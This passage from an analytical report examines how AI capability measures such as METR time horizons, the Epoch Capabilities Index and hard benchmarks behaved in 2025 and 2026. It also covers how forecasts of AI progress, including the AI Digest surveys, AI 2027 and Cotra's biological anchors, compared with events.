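The result lies between the two fastest forecasts and corresponds to a doubling time of 104 days. Over half a year, the choice of doubling time mattered much more than the choice between a straight line and a slow exponential, whose forecasts were 22 minutes apart.

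The comparison is inexact because it mixes figures from before and after March, when METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. A term in the formula had made all the curves too shallow, which inflated the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Akimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*, recorded METR's first figure for Opus 4.6 as 14.5 hours, and the corrected figure is 11 hours and 59 minutes. GPT-5's 214 minutes and the three doubling times predate the correction. If GPT-5's true figure were 20% lower, the fastest forecast would fall to about 706 minutes, close to the 719 minutes measured for Opus 4.6.

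The choice of tasks matters even more. METR (2026) also calculated horizons using only tasks whose text and solutions had never been public. Most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 431 minutes, close to the slowest exponential. Most of the difference came from a few public research tasks that reward optimisation, such as speeding up a program. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the result mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can move the estimate.

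Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. All four forecasts lie inside that interval. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. But even the lower bound of 5 hours is well above the ceiling of 200 minutes.

### Where METR's chart ran out

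By February METR had called its revised tasks "nearly saturated" (METR, 2026). METR can locate a model's 50% horizon only if the model fails plenty of the tasks. It had about 230 tasks, none of which would take a person longer than 30 hours. Thirty-one would take at least eight hours, but people had been timed on only five of those, and METR relied on estimates for the rest.

With so few hard tasks, the estimate for a strong model depends on how it does on the easy ones. When METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. A few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve of success rate against task length shallow, and without them it could fall more steeply and reach 50% at a shorter task length.

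The task lengths are uncertain as well. METR found that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are the most likely to be too high, so the strongest models' time horizons are probably overestimated. Correcting for this might shorten them by about 30%, although METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

METR added OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in April, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May. When it added Mythos, which measured at or above 16 hours, METR also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. After that, the chart could still show that a new model was very good at these tasks, but not how much better it was than the last one.

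Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected to the alarm over this result. He pointed out that Mythos had exhausted the tasks only at a 50% success rate, which he considers a low bar, and that they could still measure plenty of further progress at 80% or 95%. The tasks also covered only software. He is right that the chart shows little about reliability. But any fixed success rate can be used to test whether growth is still exponential, and Kwa and colleagues had found almost identical doubling times at 50% and 80%.

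### Other measures in 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no maximum, so it did not reach a limit in the same way. By Epoch AI's figures, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so the best score has risen in roughly a straight line for two years, faster than it did before.

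This is the clearest evidence that progress did not slow in June 2025. It does not show exponential growth, since the index has no doubling time. Ho and colleagues' formula would convert the 17-point gain into a 15-fold increase in task length, or a doubling about every 100 days, which is similar to METR's recent rates. But Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to much weaker models, and nobody can check it against the latest ones without reliable time horizons for them, which don't yet exist.

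Scores on two difficult benchmarks rose much faster. One is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 problems, after finding errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath as a whole. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on this version in September, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The corrections may account for a few percentage points of the increase, since no model can be expected to match a wrong answer.

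ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive environments that people can solve without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported a best score of 0.5% for the models available at its release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the software that manages what a model sees and remembers between moves. OpenAI had designed some of that harness's features. The foundation treats 62.7% as the comparable figure. The 37-point difference between Astra's two scores comes from the change of harness, not from progress over time.

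These scores make it very hard to believe that progress halted in 2025, but they don't show whether the growth is exponential or an S-curve, because a percentage can't rise above 100. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 levelled off in September 2026 because there were no problems left to solve.

### Signs of acceleration in November

The newest evidence raised a third possibility, that AI may shorten the doubling time by helping to develop better AI. Growth would then be faster than exponential for as long as the doubling time kept shrinking. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic investigating whether this was happening, and published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

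METR's best guess was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, one of the main pieces of evidence was a plot of test scores for every model Anthropic had built, including three that were better than any the public had seen. The line became about twice as steep around October 2025. METR ruled out extra computing power as the explanation and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

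Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much.

The result also depends on the unreleased models. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably conclude that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Including the internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. Epoch AI's index of public models does not show the pace doubling. Both findings can be true because Epoch AI tracks the best model from any company,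 and a single company can speed up partly by catching up with the others.

On 20 November METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tasks include some that would take people far longer than any in the old set. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, especially where a program can check the answer. The models did worse when the work required judgement. When asked to design new tests for AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

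Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a related criticism using OpenAI's and Google's data on work inside the companies. Models there could complete only much shorter tasks than METR's chart suggests. At OpenAI, the length of the tasks that models could complete with an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of the chart predicts. Four months is a short period, and people may hand over harder work as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate. But if the slower growth continues, METR's measure could keep doubling while AI's usefulness in ordinary research grows at a very different rate.

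### Why the measurements cannot reveal a ceiling

In the logistic equation, a distant ceiling has little effect on current growth. Growth at level P is slower than exponential growth by the fraction P/K, where K is the ceiling. Suppose time horizons initially double every 131 days and eventually level off at a month of human work, about 10,000 minutes. When the horizon is 719 minutes, growth is only 7% slower than without a ceiling, and the doubling time has risen to 141 days. With a ceiling of a working year, or 120,000 minutes, growth is 0.6% slower.

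METR could not detect either effect, because its interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 13. But starting from Opus 4.6, the curve with the first ceiling would reach its inflection point in about June 2027, while the curve with the second would reach it in the autumn of 2028, when its horizon would be half a year's work.

Anyone who fits a ceiling to such data will get an unstable answer. METR says it doesn't use a logistic curve because small differences in the early data lead to "wildly different asymptotes". For example, soon after METR measured Opus 4.6, the blogger Akimov roughly calculated a ceiling of about 17 days for METR's tasks, more than 100 times the ceiling implied by Ge and colleagues' curve a few weeks earlier.

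Ge and colleagues agree that data alone cannot rule out either shape. The logarithm of the horizon would bend clearly if the doubling time kept lengthening over several models. In 2025 it lengthened over only three, each with a large margin of error. To say more about the future, a forecaster needs to know what drives the growth, just as the Zika researchers needed to know about the mosquito season.

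### What could slow the growth

Money is the most definite limit on the growth of training compute. If compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year while computation became a third cheaper each year, the cost of the largest training run would about triple annually. A run that costs $1 billion today would cost $81 billion in four years, $2.2 trillion in seven and $59 trillion in ten, about half of the world's current annual output. Growth at this rate must therefore slow within roughly a decade, and probably sooner, because chip factories and power stations take years to build. Cheaper chips would delay the slowdown, and better algorithms could keep capabilities growing for some time after it.

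Reinforcement learning, which drove much of the progress after 2024, faces a nearer limit. A company that uses 1% of its compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount a hundredfold without buying more chips. Once the share reaches 50%, the company can only double it. After that, reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the company's total compute. The short doubling times since 2024 may partly reflect this one-time shift, in which case they would lengthen even if spending kept growing at its usual rate.

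AI could overcome both limits by making research much more productive, but research has its own bottlenecks. New ideas need testing, and the tests use scarce computing power. Davidson (2026) had heard the strongest version of this objection from economists. In *Updates from METR report*, he says he thinks the doubling of Anthropic's pace rules that version out, because more labour did speed up progress, but he still finds it plausible that compute will become the bottleneck later. Some better algorithms may also work only in very large models, so researchers could not discover them without ever larger training runs.

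Cost matters too, since a company will use AI for research only where it is better value than paying people. METR compared the two on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, each further 1% improvement took people roughly 16 hours of work and cost about $2,500. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run on the same problem. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, found no improvements that held up when checked. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. AI was better value than people only up to a certain budget, which ranged from nothing to $3,300 depending on the model.

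The contest covers a single problem that people had already optimised at least 77 times, and newer models may do better. But its break-even budget, unlike METR's time horizons, rises only if AI becomes worth paying for on larger projects. If that budget grew as fast as the time horizon has, AI would soon be cheaper than human researchers on projects costing hundreds of thousands of dollars. If it stayed near $3,000 while the time horizon kept doubling, cost would be limiting AI's useful work in a way that the time horizon doesn't measure.

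## How forecasts for 2025 and 2026 came out

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI developments in 2025. Their median forecasts for benchmark scores were mostly accurate, but they expected the leading AI companies to earn about half of what those companies earned. Forecasts made in early 2026 more often underestimated the pace of progress, even when the forecasters expected it to be very fast.

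### Five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey

AI Digest found the survey's 421 respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. So the respondents were not typical of the public, or even of AI researchers.

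AI Digest ran a survey asking people to forecast the best score at the end of 2025 on each of five benchmarks related to AI research. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the figures in brackets include it.

| Benchmark | Best score when people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
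| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The two closest forecasts were partly lucky. On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code a model starts with and 1 is the score of a strong human solution. The result of 1.13 comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems. Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI were not tested and might have scored higher. On FrontierMath, errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. The median forecast was about 30% below the result among people who answered before o3 and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards.

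A few dozen people explained their forecasts. For Cybench, some did not extrapolate and wrote only that the tasks seemed hard. Others expected companies to withhold high scores, because a model that wins hacking competitions might attract attention from regulators, but companies published the scores.

The explanations for SWE-bench Verified were more careful, but the forecast was still too high. Respondents argued that companies were training their models to do well on it, that its tasks suited reasoning models, and that scores rise quickly in the steep part of an S-curve. They expected the share of unsolved problems to fall from 28% to 12%, but it fell only to 19%. Epoch AI found that the models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems, so the median forecast required a single model to do as well as all of them combined.

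About two in five respondents also gave usable 80% intervals. On the five benchmarks, these contained the result 81% of the time on average, ranging from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. This is far better than in 2021, when forecasters considered the eventual MATH score almost impossible. However, the respondents who gave usable intervals may have been more careful than the rest.

### Revenue, public concern and risk levels

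The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (one month's revenue times 12) was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the forecasters' 80% intervals included the actual figure.

Part of the error came from the survey, which gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI later put the end-of-year total at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion if applied to the later figure. Revenue grew by a factor of almost 4.8, so the outdated figure and the low growth forecast contributed about equally to the error.

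Exponential growth bias is a poor explanation for the low revenue forecasts. There is little compounding to neglect over a single year, and many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, so they were thinking in factors but chose one that was too small. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who came third in the survey, reports in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that she also guessed too low, predicting $17 billion, while her forecasts for most benchmarks were too high. She points out that this is the reverse of the usual belief that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate practical use.

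Respondents overestimated public concern. They expected the share of Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4% to 2%, but it rose to about 0.6%. A few forecast more than 5% because they expected alarm about jobs or safety. The question is a crude measure because someone who worries a lot about AI but slightly more about prices isn't counted.

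AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' dangers. The median forecast was a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and only 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. OpenAI's criteria for the last category covered substantial help for people with only basic training, as well as truly new threats. Many had argued that models would not invent such threats, but respondents had underestimated how much models could help people with basic training.

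### Why longer timelines made little difference

Epoch AI compared respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The later group scored slightly better on the benchmark questions, averaging 0.059 against −0.014. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good at forecasting, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time.

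People with short timelines tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. This helped them on Cybench and OSWorld, where the median forecast was too low, and hurt them on SWE-bench Verified. But 90% of all respondents expected human-level machines by 2040, so even a "longer" timeline usually meant the 2030s.

Forecasters who expect the same benchmark scores next year can also disagree about what those scores mean. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects general AI much sooner than Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who thinks it will take several decades. Epoch AI says a crucial difference between them is how far they think benchmarks reflect progress towards general AI.

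The respondents' accurate benchmark forecasts are limited evidence of when human-level machines will arrive. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says this accuracy would "naively" suggest that the world is on course for such machines in 2030, but someone who expected them in 2038 could have made the same benchmark forecasts.

### The public, experts and superforecasters in 2026

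The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them about METR's 80% time horizon, which then stood at 1.5 hours. The medians come from its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and the doubling times are calculated from them.

| | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
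|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Doubling time this implies for the rest of 2026 | 255 days | 216 days | 209 days |
| Year in which it reaches 8 hours | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Doubling time this implies after 2026 | 7 to 8 years | 2.4 to 3.2 years | 10 to 20 months |

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year, and only 18 and 24 minutes below the other two medians.

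The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts fit exponential growth, but at an outdated rate, close to METR's long-run doubling time of 207 days. METR's January estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 was 131 days, which would have given a time horizon of 5.8 hours by the end of the year.

The forecasts of when the horizon would reach eight hours are harder to understand. At the long-run rate, a horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The experts' median date was 2030 and the public's was 2037, so growth would have to slow abruptly. The Swiss students who judged epidemics in 2020 were much better at dates than at quantities, but here the dates look weaker. Some respondents may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, and the median horizon and median date need not come from the same people. Still, it is hard to think of a reason for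 the public's implied doubling time of seven years or more.

Superforecasters have recently raised their forecasts of AI's impact more than experts or the public have. They expected less AI progress than experts did in the persuasion tournament of 2022, and usually still did when the two groups disagreed in the panel's survey of late 2025. The panel rates AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average forecast of people who answered both times rose by 0.39 levels among superforecasters, 0.20 among experts and 0.07 among the public.

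The experts' worst miss was in programming. In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best score AI would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

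A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's underlying success rate runs from about 15% to 58%. The forecast was still badly wrong, but the result doesn't show that five years of progress had happened in a few weeks.

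The groups differ much less on the economy. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median economist, AI company employee, policy researcher, skilled forecaster and member of the public all expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but US economic growth of only 2.5% a year.

### How AI 2027 compared with events

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might take over programming at a leading company in early 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of events in the scenario takes about 18 months.

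| | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The 65% figure depends on how one counts. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction, which gave 58% to 66%. The individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These are higher because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace in a corrected version of the forecast, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the project's original published graph, which contained an error.

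The estimate later rose. A note that Lifland and Kokotajlo added in July put it at about 75%, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90% in August. By then the project had dropped its oldest predictions from the calculation, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, where the actual gain was only a fifth of the predicted gain, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from faster progress. The conclusion that the scenario was too fast is more reliable than any particular percentage, because all the overall estimates are below 100%.

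The scenario also depicted faster progress than some of its creators expected. Lifland's median date for an AI that programs better than the best people was 2030, three years later than in the scenario. The grade therefore applies to the scenario's pace, not to the accuracy of his forecast. The forecasters also graded themselves, which required several judgements, such as how much AI had been speeding up research before the scenario began.

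Their less technical predictions did worse. In the scenario, China's government brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026 and makes computing power a priority. The August update found no sign of this. It lists the prediction about public attention to AI as the largest error, but questions whether the chosen poll was a good measure. Lifland and Kokotajlo had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in early 2026 they estimated the lead at zero to two months.

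A typical path at the scenario's speed has an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, in December 2026. Getting there from the Mythos result in May would take more than five doublings in under eight months, or one every 45 days.

### Early results for 2026

AI Digest closed its survey for 2026 on 25 January. The questions concern the end of the year, so nobody can score the answers yet. But several forecasters have checked their own predictions early.

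On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that METR's longest 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she went a little higher because growth might have sped up. In February, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra later wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her forecast had been much too conservative, and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours by December. Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025) had given a 55% chance of 20 hours. The 20-hour and 24-hour forecasts were both above the 16-hour limit of METR's chart, so the chart could not settle either one.

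Cotra also predicted that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from 154 to 169, and it had reached 167 by September. She extended a past trend in both forecasts. The index had recently been rising at a steady rate, but with METR's data she had to choose between a slow doubling time and a fast one, and she stayed close to the slow one.

She had also named five tasks that she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports how they stood on 13 August. AI had done two of the easier tasks, beating Pokémon games and solving the hardest problem of the year's Mathematical Olympiad, and it could probably make a simple visual novel. A coherent four-minute film seemed close. Cotra was unsure whether AI could organise a child's birthday party. Only one of the harder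 tasks was arguably done, as AI had proved new theorems that might merit publication in a leading journal, though perhaps it could not yet write the papers.

Based on her probabilities, she expected AI to complete roughly four easy tasks and one hard one by December. AI had nearly reached that point in August, which fits her own judgment that progress was 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. But she had chosen tasks that are easy to specify, which also tend to be easier for AI. AI still clearly couldn't organize a wedding with 100 guests, where plans keep changing and mistakes are expensive.

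Progress in programming also surprised other forecasters with short timelines. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that progress had been faster than the project expected for three to five months, and it shortened the estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster describes being surprised by the models of late 2025 and then again by their successors. The MMLU forecasters of 2021 and 2022 had also made forecasts that were too low twice in a row.

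Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* recalls that people who extrapolate AI trends had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027, and considers this prediction largely fulfilled. The evidence includes start-ups' claims of large profits on prediction markets, which are weak because founders who lost money have less reason to talk about it. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) provides firmer evidence, reporting that in July the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer find a statistically significant difference between AI and skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. This suggests that their accuracy is similar but doesn't yet show that AI is better.

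### Who was too slow, and about what

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts with AI progress in the 18 months to October 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that he underestimated it too. He thinks only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only a little, since what they expected within six months took six to 18. But 18 months is three times as long as they expected, a larger error than the one in *AI 2027*. A customer who had planned around such a prediction could have waited an extra year.

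Forecasts about politics and public opinion have a different record. In *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, foresaw chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and AI agents. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that Kokotajlo's technical predictions held up, while those about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly did not. Nardo's explanation is that forecasters could extend straight lines on logarithmic charts for AI's abilities but had no such method for politics. The errors about China and public concern fit this explanation.

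Revenue fits this less neatly, because it had a clear upward trend and the AI Digest respondents still set the growth rate too low. Their median forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. Leopold Aschenbrenner erred in the other direction, predicting annualised revenue of $100 billion by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do* calls this his clearest miss and gives a best figure of $60 billion, which makes his forecast too high by a factor of 1.7.

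## How much weight to give short timelines: methods and estimates, 2020 to 2026

Readers can't yet check a forecast of when AI will do most intellectual work against the outcome, as they can with a forecast of next year's benchmark scores once the year is over. They have to judge it by its method, its definitions and the errors already found. One of the most closely examined of these forecasts comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which gave a median of 2052. Many forecasters now consider that date too late, though it is still 26 years away.

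### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know when to expect "transformative AI". She defined this as AI that would speed up world economic growth about tenfold, to 20–30% a year. She set out to estimate how much compute it would take to train such an AI, and then work out when someone could afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains the steps.

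The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, and each fires roughly once a second, so the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Cotra assumed that AI would be ten times less efficient. Such a network would have about 10¹⁵ parameters, nearly 6,000 times as many as GPT-3. The compute needed to train it depends on how long it must act before it learns whether it did well, which is an instant for someone playing a slot machine but may be ten years for the founder of a company. Cotra tried delays of minutes, hours and years.

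She also tried three other comparisons. The first used the 10²⁴ operations a brain performs from birth to about age 30. The second used evolution, multiplying 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals and 10⁵ operations per animal per second. She treated every animal as a tiny worm because the larger ones barely change the total. The third treated the human genome as a model with 750 million parameters.

| Anchor | Compute needed with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
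|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% of the weight, as Epoch AI explains, went to the possibility that all the anchors were much too low.

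In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, so 10³³ would have cost $10 quadrillion. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the amount needed every two to three years. She expected the largest training budget to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. For the 10³³ anchor, with t as the number of years since 2020, a simplified version of her calculation is

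cost = $10¹⁶ × 2^(−t/2.5) × 2^(−t/2.5)

budget = $10⁹ × 2^((t−5)/2)

The two meet when t is about 20, in 2040. Cotra's full model gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Its median is later than 2040 partly because it includes anchors that need far more compute. When she shared the report, Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that her numbers were "very much in flux".

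### Why 2052 now looks too late

In February 2026 Scott Alexander returned to Cotra's forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He found that progress had come mainly from compute, as she expected, and that she had roughly foreseen both the growth in spending and the fall in the price of computation. Her big mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when by Epoch AI's figures their efficiency tripled each year. Changing only that number in the simplified calculation moves the date from 2040 to 2030.

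Cotra based her number mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not work on it directly. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be discovered. She had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

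Alexander had tested the model in 2022 by changing the weights of the anchors, the growth of the economy, the share of the economy that anyone would spend on training, and both halving times. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, but this is weak evidence that the forecast was robust, because some of his changes brought the date forward and others pushed it back, so they partly cancelled out. Changing one input at a time would have better shown which one mattered.

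He may now overstate that input's effect. He says that putting Epoch AI's growth rates into a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, a successor to Cotra's, brings its date forward to 2030. *Takeoff speeds update* carries out a recalculation of this kind, and there the growth rates alone move the date only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change comes from a guess that the AI of 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowers the compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Such guesses are hard to ground in data, according to the post itself.

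*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the method itself was unsound. A rough estimate built from five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, will typically be off by a factor of

2^√5 ≈ 4.7

That is often good enough. But if one guess is unrelated to the real quantity, so is the result, and averaging it with others doesn't help. According to the essay, the count of operations in prehistoric worms was a sign that this had happened. Alexander argues in defence that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that the most plausible one alone gives nearly the same date. The essay's reply is that absurd estimates at both ends are a reason to distrust the ones in the middle.

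Alexander also points out that GPT-5 used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4, while earlier models in the series used about 100 times as much as their predecessors. Much of the progress came from letting models reason for longer, which Cotra had not modelled. Her critic Eliezer Yudkowsky had predicted that some new approach would make her calculation irrelevant, but Alexander considers longer reasoning too small a change to count as an example.

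Others can check only the growth rates in Cotra's method. Correcting them made the method more useful, but the anchors remain untested. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, defended the approach in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* as the best available, though he considered it better suited to setting limits than to predicting a year. Lin, in *Biological Anchors external review*, questioned even the upper limit, because knowing how much computation evolution used doesn't help if nobody can say which set of algorithms a computer should search.

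### Current estimates and their definitions

In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to about 2040, partly because she decided that automating AI research would be enough to transform the world. The estimates below also depend heavily on how forecasters define the event they are predicting and on what they assume.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to program | See below | Median mid-2028 |
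| Eli Lifland, April 2026 | The same | See below | Median mid-2030 |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | The same | Progress is as fast as technically feasible | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI", a short list of tests | None | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI", a harder list that includes robotics | None | Median October 2032 |
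| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | It happens before 2100 | Median 2047 |
| The institute's experts, spring 2026 | The same | It happens before 2100 | Median 2050 |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey of 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | No major disruption of science | Median 2047 |
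| The same survey | Machines can fully take over every occupation | No major disruption of science | Median 2116 |

The first three forecasters belong to the AI Futures Project, and their date applies to a single profession. The project has a separate, later milestone for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In August, it clarified that its forecasts assume nobody slows development down, which only some of its members had assumed until then. If there were, for example, a 25% chance that governments or companies would delay the technology past 2030, Halstead's 60% would fall to 45%.

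The institute's condition, by contrast, makes its experts' median earlier than it would otherwise be. They put the chance of such AI before 2100 at 80%, and their median of 2050 assumes that it arrives before 2100. Their overall chance of such AI by 2050 is therefore about 40%, below the 50% that defines a median.

The last two rows come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under the researchers' direction. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap to the fact that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology. But respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, so much of the gap seems to come from the wording. Sarma and colleagues also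 say that asking about the same event in different ways can change the answer by 10 to 15 years.

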